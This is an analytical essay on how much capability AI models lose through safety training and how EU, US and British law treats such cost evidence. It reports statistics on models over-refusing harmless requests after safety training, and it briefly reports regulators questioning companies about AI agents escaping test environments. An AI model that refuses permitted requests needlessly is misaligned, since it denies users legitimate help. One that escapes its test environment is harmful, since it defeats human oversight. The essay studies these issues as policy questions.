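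A model's starting level of safety matters because released models already differ widely in how often they refuse. Before the additional training, the four models refused between 5 and 83 percent of OR-Bench requests, and afterwards they refused between 25 and 50 percent. The same recipe reduced over-refusal in models that had refused often and increased it in Llama 3.1, which had rarely refused. A prescribed recipe may therefore do the most harm to developers that have already done careful safety work.

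The training procedure can change the cost even when the model and data stay the same. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, rewarded two models for giving answers that matched the safety judgement in their own reasoning. They changed only a small set of parameters, chosen because the model relies on them when it uses its reasoning to write an answer. As a control, they trained an equal number of randomly chosen parameters in the same way:

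| Model and parameters trained | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (%) | XSTest's harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, selected parameters | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, random parameters | 1.9 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, before training | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, selected parameters | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, random parameters | 1.9 | 46.8 |

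The choice of parameters changed Qwen3's over-refusal by about 46 points at almost the same level of safety. No sensible developer would choose parameters at random, so ordinary methods probably differ by less. Even so, two developers with identical models could report very different capability losses because one had a better procedure.

The fit between the safety data and the model may also matter, as the conflicting results for STAR-1 suggested. The October study is consistent with this. All four models refused more harmless requests after fine-tuning on answers written by Gemma 4 than after the later DPO stage, which used their own answers. But the DPO stage also used a different training method and a different selection of requests, so the study can't confirm that the source of the answers made the difference.

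Developers also serve people in different languages. Olmo 3's rate of refusing harmless requests hardly changed in English, from 10.3 to 10.1 percent, but its average across all tested languages rose from 2.7 to 19.8 percent. An English-only study would have shown no increase in over-refusal and misled a developer whose customers mostly write in other languages.

Finally, the capability lost to safety training depends on the product built with the model. In Campbell and colleagues' study, refusal rates varied widely between cyber-defence tasks, so a company that sells log analysis and one that sells advice on securing systems could use the same model and lose very different amounts of capability.

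A model's settings can also change the figure. *Who Pays More for Safety?* includes a second set of results for Qwen3, apparently with reasoning switched on. In those results, the Safety Cost in English is 41.3 percent instead of 57.4, and the gap between English and the other languages nearly disappears. A developer who offers both modes would need a figure for each.

These influences can reinforce or offset one another, so a lawmaker can't take one family's figure and correct it separately for size, language and other differences. Nobody has measured those corrections, and their combined effect may not equal their sum.

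### Predicting the cost for the next family

The practical question is how far the cost for an unmeasured family might lie from the measured ones. Suppose, in an invented example, that five unrelated families lose 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 7.5 points at the same level of safety. The average loss is 3.0 points. The standard deviation s, which measures how much the families differ, is

s = √(sum of squared distances from the average ÷ (k − 1)),

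where k is the number of families. Here s is √(32.5 ÷ 4), or about 2.85 points. Two different 95 percent intervals follow from it:

interval for the average = average ± t × s ÷ √k

prediction interval for the next family = average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k).

The multiplier t, which is 2.78 for five families, allows for the uncertainty in estimating s from so few. The interval for the average loss runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 points, and the prediction interval for a sixth family from about −5.7 to 11.7, where negative values mean a gain in capability.

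The prediction interval is wider because it covers two kinds of uncertainty. The researchers don't know the true average exactly, and the next family will differ from that average anyway. Measuring more families reduces the first kind but not the second. If the average and the standard deviation stayed the same, the intervals would change like this:

| Families measured | Interval for the average loss (points) | Prediction interval for the next family (points) |
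|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 to 6.5 | −5.7 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −3.8 to 9.8 |
| 20 | 1.7 to 4.3 | −3.1 to 9.1 |

Measuring more families would never narrow the prediction interval to less than about 5.6 points either side of the average. A report that gave only the interval for the average could make a rule look safe for nearly everyone, even if some developers lost three times as much capability as the average.

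The formulas assume that capability losses follow a bell curve and that the measured families are a random sample of those the rule would cover. Five measurements are too few to test the first assumption, and the value of 7.5 suggests a long upper tail. A rougher calculation doesn't assume a bell curve. If the next family is as likely as each of the five measured families to have the largest loss, it has a one-in-six chance of losing more than 7.5 points.

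Part of the 2.85-point standard deviation between families comes from measurement error. If each family's figure has a standard error of 1.5 points, the true figures have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Longer tests and repeated training could reduce the measurement error, but the families would still differ.

Researchers can't estimate the spread from one family, because the sum of squared distances and k − 1 are both zero, so the formula for s gives zero divided by zero. Testing that family on another 10,000 questions doesn't help. It could establish that the family that loses the most in the example loses between 7.3 and 7.7 points, but that would be a very poor estimate for the other four.

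In the October study, refusals of harmless requests fell by 4.0 points in the original Apertus and rose by 0.8 in Llama 3.1. Someone who had seen only these two results might have expected little change in Olmo 3, but its refusals rose by 17.1 points. The prediction interval calculated from the first two families runs from about −54 to 51 points, so it would have shown that two results were too few to rule out such a rise.

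Related models don't count as separate families in these calculations. All three models in *Safety Tax* came from the same Qwen model, so they provide little evidence about developers who start from a different one. The two Apertus versions and the two Qwen families have a similar problem, though their results show that even a developer's own figure may be out of date by the next release.

### What one family can show

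A good study of one model family can show that a model can reach a given level of safety, and how much capability that family loses in getting there. Showing that other developers would lose about the same amount requires studying several families.

One model that meets a standard is enough to refute the objection that nobody can. If a single 8-billion-parameter model answers fewer than 2 percent of a fixed set of harmful requests, models of that size can evidently meet that limit. Testing more model families would show how many developers could meet it. The developer still has to show separately that the model remains useful.

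Researchers can support a claim about one family's own capability loss without testing other developers' models, but they need to measure that loss more carefully. This takes a suitable comparison model, tests that detect the likely losses, and enough questions and training runs to rule out chance.

More evidence from one family doesn't strengthen a claim about the others. A regulator who says that developers "will lose about 2 points" based on one company's models is assuming that the differences between families are small. The two studies above give little reason to assume that, and courts have objected before when regulators relied on unrepresentative data.

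### A study that could support a general figure

A study meant to support a figure for all developers should begin with a public protocol. Before training, the researchers would name the model families, languages, tests and required level of safety. They would also state how large a capability loss they would accept and how they would treat models that fail to reach the required safety, since leaving those models out would make the average loss look too small. A fixed protocol prevents the researchers from choosing the benchmark or group of languages that gives the most convenient answer.

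The sample might include two sizes of model from each of eight developers. The developers should have trained their models separately, on different data, and none of the models should have been trained on another's outputs. Including two sizes per developer would help separate the effect of size from other differences between families. The sample also has to resemble the models the law would cover. Small open-weight models would be poor evidence for a rule about the most capable commercial systems, so some developers of closed models would have to take part.

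For each model, the researchers would train one version on safety data and another on the same amount of neutral data, as Yoon and colleagues did for Qwen3 8B. Training each version three times would take 96 runs in total. Small models are affordable to train, since Yoon and colleagues used eight graphics processors for theirs. The developers of the largest models would probably have to do the training themselves while outsiders supervised.

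The researchers should compare capability losses at equal safety, for example when each model answers 5 percent of a fixed set of harmful requests. They would have to apply safety training at several strengths until every model reaches that level, which would take more than the 96 runs.

The protocol also has to specify who chooses the safety training method. If the law would prescribe a particular method, the test should use that method on every family. If the law would only set a level of safety, each developer should be free to use its own best method, with similar time and computing power for tuning. Using one method for every family in that case would measure how well the method suits each model, and might greatly overstate how much capability developers would lose.

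The researchers should hold back at least one model family. With eight families, they would calculate a prediction interval from seven, publish it, and only then measure the eighth. If the eighth family's capability loss falls outside the interval, they have good reason to doubt the general figure. A loss inside the interval is reassuring only if the interval is narrow, since almost any result would fall within one as wide as −5.7 to 11.7.

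The protocol should therefore limit the upper end of the prediction interval. With all eight families measured, the upper end is the average loss plus about 2.5 standard deviations. If a lawmaker accepts a loss of up to 5 points and the average loss is 1 point, the standard deviation must be below about 1.6 points. If the families differ more than that, a larger sample might help slightly, but the researchers may have to conclude that no single figure describes every developer.

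People who have no stake in the recipe or the models should run the tests. Neuwinger and colleagues evaluated their own dataset, partly on a model that their university helped to develop, and Zhang and colleagues evaluated their own method. The evaluators should also have native speakers check a sample in each language and publish the results for each question.

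## What courts and regulators require of cost evidence

The evidence courts require before a regulator may act depends on the legal test and, especially in the United States, on what the regulator must achieve under the statute. Courts don't require a study of eight developers. The closest precedents concern lime kilns, waste water and lead dust, where regulators also had to set limits for whole industries from measurements at a few plants.

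### Proportionality in the European Union

Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the aims of the treaties. The usual statement of the test comes from the European Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), in which makers of veterinary medicines challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. It has three steps:

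- The measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim.
- If several measures are suitable, lawmakers must choose the least burdensome.
- The disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

Suppose that an EU rule required a form of refusal training that lowers reasoning scores by 5 points, and that a filter could block as many dangerous answers with 1 percent more computation. The rule would pass the first step but might well fail the second. If no such filter existed, the dispute would move to the third step, where a court would weigh the 5-point loss against the harm that the training prevents.

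Judges seldom do this weighing in full. In Fedesa, the Court gave EU lawmakers wide discretion over agricultural policy and said it would annul a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate. It upheld the ban, while accepting that some traders might suffer substantial losses. According to Max-EuP's *Principle of Proportionality* (2012), an encyclopedia entry, the Court applied the same light test to banana imports in 1994, and critics have complained since the 1990s that it neglects the third step.

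Judges review national laws more closely than EU acts. *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017) explains that they usually test an EU act by asking whether it is manifestly disproportionate, and a national law by asking whether the member state could have used a less restrictive measure. The same cost evidence could therefore be enough to support an EU regulation but too weak to support a national law that restricts trade in AI services.

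Lawmakers must collect the facts even when courts review their decisions lightly. In 2004 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, separated 65 percent of the EU's cotton subsidies from production and left 35 percent tied to growing cotton. Spain argued that the 35 percent would not keep its farmers growing cotton, and it won its case at the European Court of Justice in *Kingdom of Spain v Council of the European Union* (2006).

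According to a Commission summary on the Austrian Parliament's website, the EU had failed to carry out an impact study, count the cost of family labour, or consider the effect on the ginning industry, which separates cotton fibre from the seeds. Leaving out labour can reverse a conclusion about profit. If cotton seems to earn a farmer 200 euros more per hectare than other crops but takes 300 euros' worth of extra family labour, the farmer is better off growing another crop.

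The Court held that the Council had to show which facts it had considered, and the Council couldn't. It did not decide that the subsidy was too low. The old scheme stayed in force until lawmakers replaced it, and a Commission spokesman in Dawn's *Court scraps EU cotton aid regime* said the ruling did not affect the principle of the reform. Three ginning firms later sued for compensation and lost because they hadn't shown that the Council's breach caused their losses (European Court of Justice, 2010).

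A study of an AI rule would have a similar gap if it measured benchmark scores but left out over-refusal, or the effect on companies that build products on other developers' models. The study need not be an official impact assessment, though. In Czech Republic v Parliament and Council (2019), a case about firearms, the Court accepted that lawmakers could do without one if they had enough other information. So a challenger has to show that an EU measure is manifestly inappropriate, and the institutions have to show the factual basis for choosing it.

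### Review of agency rules in the United States

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American judges can set aside an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983) is the leading case on what those terms mean. The federal traffic safety agency had withdrawn a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It reasoned that most carmakers would fit automatic belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags.

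An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how its choice follows from them. Its rule fails in court if the agency overlooked an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. In State Farm, the agency couldn't justify its decision merely by saying that the benefits were uncertain. The challenger has to show that the decision was arbitrary, but judges look only at the reasons and evidence the agency had when it decided. A regulator that bases an AI rule on one company's figure therefore can't normally defend the rule with a better study done after the lawsuit begins.

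Whether an agency must consider cost depends on the statute. Before regulating toxic emissions from power plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide whether doing so was "appropriate and necessary", and it treated cost as irrelevant to that decision. It later estimated that compliance would cost 9.6 billion dollars a year. It could value the benefits of cutting the toxic pollutants at only 4 to 6 million dollars, though it valued the accompanying cuts in other pollution at 37 to 90 billion. In Michigan v. EPA (2015), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the EPA should have considered cost when deciding whether to regulate.

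Gibson Dunn (2015), a law firm, quotes the majority's view that "any disadvantage could be termed a cost". On that reading, the costs of an AI rule would include weaker reasoning and needless refusals as well as the developer's expenses. The majority didn't require a formal calculation in dollars and left the EPA to decide how to account for cost.

According to the case summary *Michigan et al. v. EPA et al* (2016), the dissenting judges replied that the EPA couldn't have measured costs accurately at the outset because the costs depended on limits it had yet to set. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, since the capability lost depends on how safe a model has to be. It could estimate the loss at several levels of safety before choosing one.

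The Harvard Law Review comment *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) compares the case of the same name with three earlier ones. In one, the statute barred any consideration of cost, and in the other two the Supreme Court accepted the agency's decision to consider it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, though they still defer a good deal to its judgement on technical facts. An agency with strong data on capability loss could still lose in court because it misread what Congress told it to weigh.

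Congress itself needs much less evidence. If it wrote a safety requirement into a statute, judges would normally ask only whether lawmakers could rationally have expected the requirement to help. They would look more closely if the law restricted free speech, and a developer might argue that a rule on what a model may say does that.

### Reasonable practicability in Britain

British safety law puts much of the burden of proof on the company. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a miner's widow sued after the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed and killed her husband. The Board argued that it couldn't afford to support every road in its mines. Its legal duty was to do what was "reasonably practicable", and Lord Justice Asquith explained that an owner must therefore weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avoid it. The owner must do this before any accident,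 and may leave the precaution out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board lost because it hadn't shown that it was.

Roughly, an employer must take a precaution unless

cost of the precaution > disproportion factor × value of the harm it prevents.

The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has not set a fixed factor. Its guidance cites figures from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Suppose a precaution costs £250,000 and prevents harm worth £100,000. It would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but with a factor of 3 the employer would have to take it, because the limit would be £300,000.

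Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer on trial has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The court decides this without deferring to the employer's opinion. Because each employer makes the case for its own workplace, nobody has to estimate an average cost for the industry. For AI, a similar duty would put the burden of proof on the developer, who can compare a model with its helpful-only version. But the developer wouldn't know for certain whether it had done enough until a court ruled, perhaps after serious harm.

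### What a few plants can prove about an industry

In *National Lime Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1980), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent back a limit on dust from lime kilns because the EPA had not shown that the plants it tested represented the industry. Producers make lime by heating limestone in rotating kilns, and the exhaust gas carries off a lot of dust. In 1978 the EPA limited the dust from new and modified kilns to 0.3 pounds per ton of limestone. Its staff had visited 39 plants that seemed to control their dust well and had measured emissions at six of them.

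As far as the judges could tell, only three of the six plants met the limit consistently. The EPA had also paid little attention to differences between plants in stone type, dust particle size and fuel. It expected new kilns to burn coal averaging about 3 percent sulphur. The two coal-burning kilns that met the limit used coal with 0.6 and 0.92 percent, and the two that failed used coal with 1.3 and 1.86 percent. With only four kilns, both failures would fall at the high-sulphur end by chance one time in six, so this pattern is weak evidence. But sulphur content was an obvious thing to check, and the EPA hadn't explained why it didn't matter.

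The EPA set aside the results from one failing plant because it didn't consider that plant's equipment the best available, but it gave hardly any valid reason for that judgment apart from the poor results. The D.C. Circuit objected that the failures could equally well mean the limit was too strict. The same objection would apply to a study of safety training that excluded every model family whose scores fell sharply and blamed the developer's training.

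The EPA had asked the producers for data on particle size, and they sent none, which made the judges suspect that the data would have hurt the producers' case. The EPA still had to justify its own limit. It didn't have to test every plant or reach 95 percent certainty, and it could rely on assumptions if it stated them and explained why it hadn't tested them. The judges would have given the EPA more leeway if the facts had been hard to find, but there were many lime plants and measuring their emissions was routine.

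Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, accepted much less direct evidence in *Kennecott v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1985). The case concerned metals and ammonia in waste water from metal producers. For copper, lead and zinc, the EPA relied on about 300 measurements from 19 plants in six other industries. For makers of salts of two rarer metals, it took the ammonia limit from a single iron and steel plant. The court upheld both choices.

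To apply a technology from another industry, the EPA had to show that the technology existed there, that the new industry could use it, and that it would probably remove enough pollution. Copper, lead and zinc producers objected that their wastewater contained far more metal than the original industry's. The EPA answered that the treatment's effectiveness depends on how easily a metal dissolves, regardless of its starting concentration, and the Fourth Circuit found that reasonable. A regulator who wants to apply a result from one model family to another needs an equally good reason to expect the same effect, and research on safety training hasn't yet provided one.

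The judges were less comfortable with the lead limit for battery recyclers. The EPA had first based it on three measurements at one battery factory, whose untreated water contained 1.0 to 1.45 milligrams of lead per litre, compared with 11 to 92 milligrams in the recyclers' water. The EPA then added 201 measurements from a plant with much dirtier water, and the court said it might have ruled differently without those measurements.

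The EPA estimated compliance costs separately for each recycling plant, compared them with the plant's revenue, and looked more closely wherever they exceeded 1 percent of revenue. A treatment system that costs 100,000 dollars a year takes 0.2 percent of revenue at a plant that earns 50 million, but 2 percent at one that earns 5 million. The EPA concluded that no plant would have to close. Kennecott therefore helps a regulator argue that one good model shows a safety standard is attainable, but it doesn't support the assumption that every developer would face the same cost.

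United Steelworkers v. Marshall (1980) deals more directly with cost. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, which by its count affected 46 industries with 70,000 workplaces. The D.C. Circuit required OSHA to show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm could meet the limit in most of its operations. OSHA also had to estimate the costs and show that they probably wouldn't threaten an industry's existence or competitive structure, even if they ruined some weaker firms.

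For each of the five industries that faced major changes, OSHA's consultants prepared low, high and best estimates of the cost. For the low estimate, they took the lowest cost per worker or per ton at any plant they had studied and applied it to the whole industry. They did the same with the highest cost for the high estimate, so they needed data from more than one plant to produce a range.

OSHA also excluded from its estimate costs that the new limit did not cause, such as the expense of bringing firms into compliance with the old limit or with other regulations. An estimate for an AI rule needs the same correction. If developers would do half of the required safety training anyway, the rule causes only the capability loss from the other half.

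According to OSHA (1981), the court upheld most of the lead standard but found too little evidence that certain industries could comply. A finding that one industry could comply didn't settle whether another could, and six industries were still disputing OSHA's new findings in a case that the D.C. Circuit (1991) decided eleven years after the first ruling. OSHA did not have to show that the benefits outweighed the costs. As Nordstrom explains, the Supreme Court held in a 1981 case about cotton dust that the statute required only a feasibility analysis.

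The three decisions differ mainly because Congress had given the agencies different tasks:

| Case | What the statute required | What the agency had to show |
|---|---|---|
| National Lime | A limit for new and modified plants that is "achievable" with "adequately demonstrated" technology | That the limit took account of the conditions at plants across the industry |
| Kennecott | "Best available technology economically achievable" | That well-run plants could reach the limit, that the technology would transfer, and that the industry could afford it |
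| United Steelworkers | Protection of workers "to the extent feasible" | That typical firms could comply in most operations and the industry would survive |

The judges' attitudes mattered too. The Fourth Circuit openly gave the EPA the benefit of the doubt on technical data, while the D.C. Circuit examined the lime tests plant by plant. But the wording of the statutes explains why the court in Kennecott could give so much weight to one exemplary plant. Congress wanted the other plants to follow the best ones towards zero pollution.

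Congress can even specify the sample. *The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Examines the MACT Floor* (Friedland, 2002) describes how the EPA set minimum standards for toxic air pollutants. It based the standard for existing plants on the best-performing 12 percent of them, and the standard for new plants on the best single plant. Where an industry has fewer than 30 plants, the statute replaces the 12 percent with the best five. A law on AI models could likewise state whether the best developer, the best few or the typical one sets the standard, which would tell the regulator how many developers it has to measure.

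### Data from many plants, with exceptions

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive starts from a much wider survey. A Commission office in Seville collects questionnaires from plants across an industry and reviews them with national governments, companies and environmental groups. Together they identify the "best available techniques" and the range of emissions that plants using them achieve. They consider cost at this stage, because a technique counts as available only if the industry could use it under economically viable conditions. The authority that issues a plant's permit then has to keep the plant's emissions within that range, but the company chooses the technique.

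Even a broad survey can't cover every plant, so the authority may set a weaker limit if meeting the usual one would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth. The disproportion must result from the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics. A company can't qualify just because it is short of money. The authority must record why it granted the exception.

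American water law also allows exceptions. In its *Steam Electric Final Rule* (1980), the EPA explains that it bases national limits on representative plants and therefore allows variances for plants that are "fundamentally different". In Weyerhaeuser v. Costle (1978, also on Justia), a case about paper mills, the D.C. Circuit held that officials considering a variance must weigh the cost against the pollution removed, but need not grant one just because a particular mill can't afford to comply. Similarly, an AI developer might get an exception if an unusual architecture made a required safeguard several times as expensive as usual, but not just because its business was losing money.

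Exceptions can make up for some uncertainty in the original estimate, but courts differ on how much. In United Steelworkers, the court greatly eased OSHA's burden of proof because relief might be available later. In National Lime, the EPA also cited the flexibility of its rules, but the court replied that Congress had still required achievable standards. If most developers need an exception, the general rule is probably based on a bad estimate.

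### How accurate advance estimates have been

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' cost estimates for 28 rules with later assessments of the same rules. It counted an estimate as accurate if the later figure was within about 25 percent of it. Agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three.

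The results look different for the cost of each unit, such as a ton of pollution removed. For EPA and OSHA rules, the estimates were often accurate, and the errors went in both directions about equally often. The agencies' larger mistake was to overestimate how much the rules would change. Since

total cost = cost per unit × number of units,

an agency can predict the cost of each ton correctly and still get the total badly wrong. If it expects a rule to remove 100,000 tons at 500 dollars a ton, it predicts a cost of 50 million dollars. If the rule removes only 60,000 tons, the cost is 30 million, but the public also gets 40 percent less of the benefit. An overestimate of total cost therefore doesn't mean that the rule was a better bargain than the agency thought.

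Harrington and colleagues trace these errors in quantity to incomplete compliance and to the difficulty of predicting what firms would have done without the rule. The cost per unit did turn out consistently lower than expected for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, because firms could look for the cheapest solution and technology improved unexpectedly.

Later reviews also had mixed results. The White House budget office examined 47 rules in its *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) and found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, but benefits more. Kopits and colleagues (2014), a group of EPA economists, looked closely at a handful of the agency's rules and had trouble finding reliable data on what firms had spent.

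Many of these samples are small, and researchers can only study rules for which somebody recorded the later costs. The samples don't justify halving every industry estimate, which critics of industry sometimes suggest doing. For AI, they do suggest making separate estimates of the capability loss per model and the number of models the rule would change. The second estimate may be less certain, because developers often add safeguards for their own reasons.

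### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Kilns and smelters change slowly enough for rulemaking to keep pace. In Kennecott, the EPA began collecting data in 1977, issued its limits in 1984 and won in court at the end of 1985. A similar process that began with InstructGPT in 2022 would end in 2030, but the extra computation for Anthropic's conversation filters fell from 23.7 percent to roughly 1 percent in about a year. A figure that is accurate when a regulator collects it can therefore be wrong by a factor of twenty when the rule takes effect. It can also turn out too low if new kinds of attack force developers to add safeguards.

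Benefits are harder to price than costs. The EPA can estimate how many people fall ill at a given level of pollution, even if it can't value every effect. But a fall in harmful answers from 60 to 5 percent on a benchmark doesn't show how many crimes or accidents were prevented. Most dangerous requests may come from curious people, and the few serious attackers may find the information elsewhere.

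Agencies that can't price a benefit sometimes calculate how large it would have to be instead:

break-even reduction in annual risk = annual cost ÷ damage from one event.

Suppose a safeguard costs developers and users a total of 50 million dollars a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cause 10 billion dollars of damage. It pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of the disaster by at least 0.5 percentage points. Under a British-style duty with a disproportion factor of 3, a reduction of about 0.17 points would make it compulsory. The calculation doesn't show how much the safeguard lowers the risk, but it gives experts a specific threshold to debate.

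The last difference is who holds the data. The EPA could measure a kiln's exhaust itself, and for the metals rule it sent questionnaires to 319 firms. With a closed model, usually only the developer can compare versions with and without a safety measure. Developers have reason to report a large capability loss if they oppose a rule, or none if they want to advertise a model as both safe and capable. In Kennecott, the Fourth Circuit said that the EPA had to consider industry's data but did not have to accept them, which helps a regulator only if it has some way of checking the figures.

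A regulator might argue that it deserves the latitude National Lime allows when facts cannot be obtained. The argument is strongest if the developers refused to cooperate and the regulator had no legal power to compel them. It is much weaker if the regulator could have demanded the results, as the European Commission can under the EU AI Act, but never asked. British law largely avoids this problem, because a developer that withheld its own measurements would have trouble proving that a precaution was grossly disproportionate.

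## Writing an AI safety requirement from measured costs

The AI safety rules that governments had adopted by the end of 2026 deal mainly with risk and disclosure. A measured loss of capability from safety training can still matter under some of them, especially in the European Union, where it can help a developer argue for one safeguard over another. If lawmakers want the measurement to set a limit or justify an exception, they have to write that into the rule.

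### Cost in the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. The Act is vague about how to do this, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The part on systemic risk is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

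Under the Code, the depth of testing and paperwork should be proportionate to the risk. Courts also ask whether a measure burdens people too much, but the Code's recital on proportionality doesn't mention lost capability. Signatories will often have to use at least the state of the art, which means the forefront of current research, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. They can use something less advanced only if it conclusively rules out the risk.

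One developer's measurement of capability loss could affect other developers through this standard. Suppose a company shows that a new kind of safety training lowers its own model's capability score by 1 point. Regulators may come to treat that training as the state of the art, and a company whose model would lose 9 points would then have to explain why it doesn't use it. The second company may have a defence under the Code, which recognises more efficient methods as advances in the state of the art if they achieve equal or better safety. To use that defence, it should measure the capability loss from both the new training and its alternative on its own model, at the same level of safety.

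The Code also favours methods that remove a danger without damaging useful abilities, such as reducing biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A developer that filters biology out of its training data could support a claim that it has not unduly reduced these capabilities by testing the model on virology or drug research, but a general benchmark would provide little evidence.

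These passages are in the recitals, which guide how signatories and regulators interpret the Code. The commitments leave a lot to the developer. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and decides which level of risk is acceptable. CSET points out that it has to do so in advance and can't simply loosen the limit before a release. The Code lists data filtering, refusal training and staged access as examples of safeguards, but Soder and Prović (2025) note in *From Code to Compliance* that it doesn't say which ones to use.

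Evaluators working under the Code could measure how much capability a model loses through safety training, but the Code does not require them to. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Evaluators could give both versions the same coding or science tests and subtract one score from the other. Signatories must also report how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do, which indicates the safety gain. If they also had to report the loss of ordinary usefulness, the Commission could compare the gain with the loss for several developers.

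### Relying on a similar model

The Code does let a developer apply a safety finding from one model to another. Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher on short tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability, apart from a negligible margin of error.
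- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed a full assessment. The developer must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, but for anyone else's it requires the developer to have all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. If the new model qualifies, the developer can skip outside evaluation and some of the reporting.

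The second condition requires large tests. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the difference between two scores on it has a standard error of about 5 points.

Lawmakers shouldn't apply the same conditions when a developer wants to use a cost figure measured on another model. Similar ability doesn't imply a similar cost. Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 started with almost equal scores on GSM8K, but after nearly the same safety training, only Olmo 3 refused many more harmless requests than before. A rule that allowed developers to use such figures should at least also require them to test the safety measure on their own model.

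### How far enforcement has got

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described them to Portuguese journalists in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office had asked the largest companies about outside testing and monitoring after release. The office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had recorded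 of agents escaping from test environments, and which had happened in Europe.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information. None of the reported questions is about lost capability.

Whether the Act covers unreleased models is also disputed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. This should matter less for cost evidence, because the Code's provision on access to a helpful-only version concerns a model already on sale.

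### American laws and bills

American states have relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Neither law sets a limit on harmful answers, so they don't depend on an estimate of how much capability a model would lose by meeting such a limit.

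A bill in Utah, HB 286, followed the same approach. It would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, which would have had to publish a safety plan. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Apparently, a bill can meet strong resistance even if it doesn't reduce any model's capability.

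Bills in Congress go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. The act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model in an emergency if its development or use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

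Lost capability would probably matter most under the duty of care. Such a duty usually depends on whether a company took reasonable precautions, and a precaution that makes a model much less useful is harder to call reasonable. A developer could then defend itself with its own measurements, much as a British employer can. Those measurements would be far less likely to help it against an emergency order, because few losses of capability would outweigh an imminent catastrophe.

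None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers and that states may still act faster than Congress. With a Republican president in office, Crowell & Moring call the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain.

### China's two limits on refusals

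A Chinese standard already sets numerical limits on both harmful compliance and over-refusal. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, and answer all others. In the standard's reference test, the assessor asks the model at least 300 questions of each kind. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and at most 5 percent of the permitted ones.

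Both limits apply to the finished product, so the assessor doesn't need a comparison model. A model can't pass by refusing everything or by answering everything.

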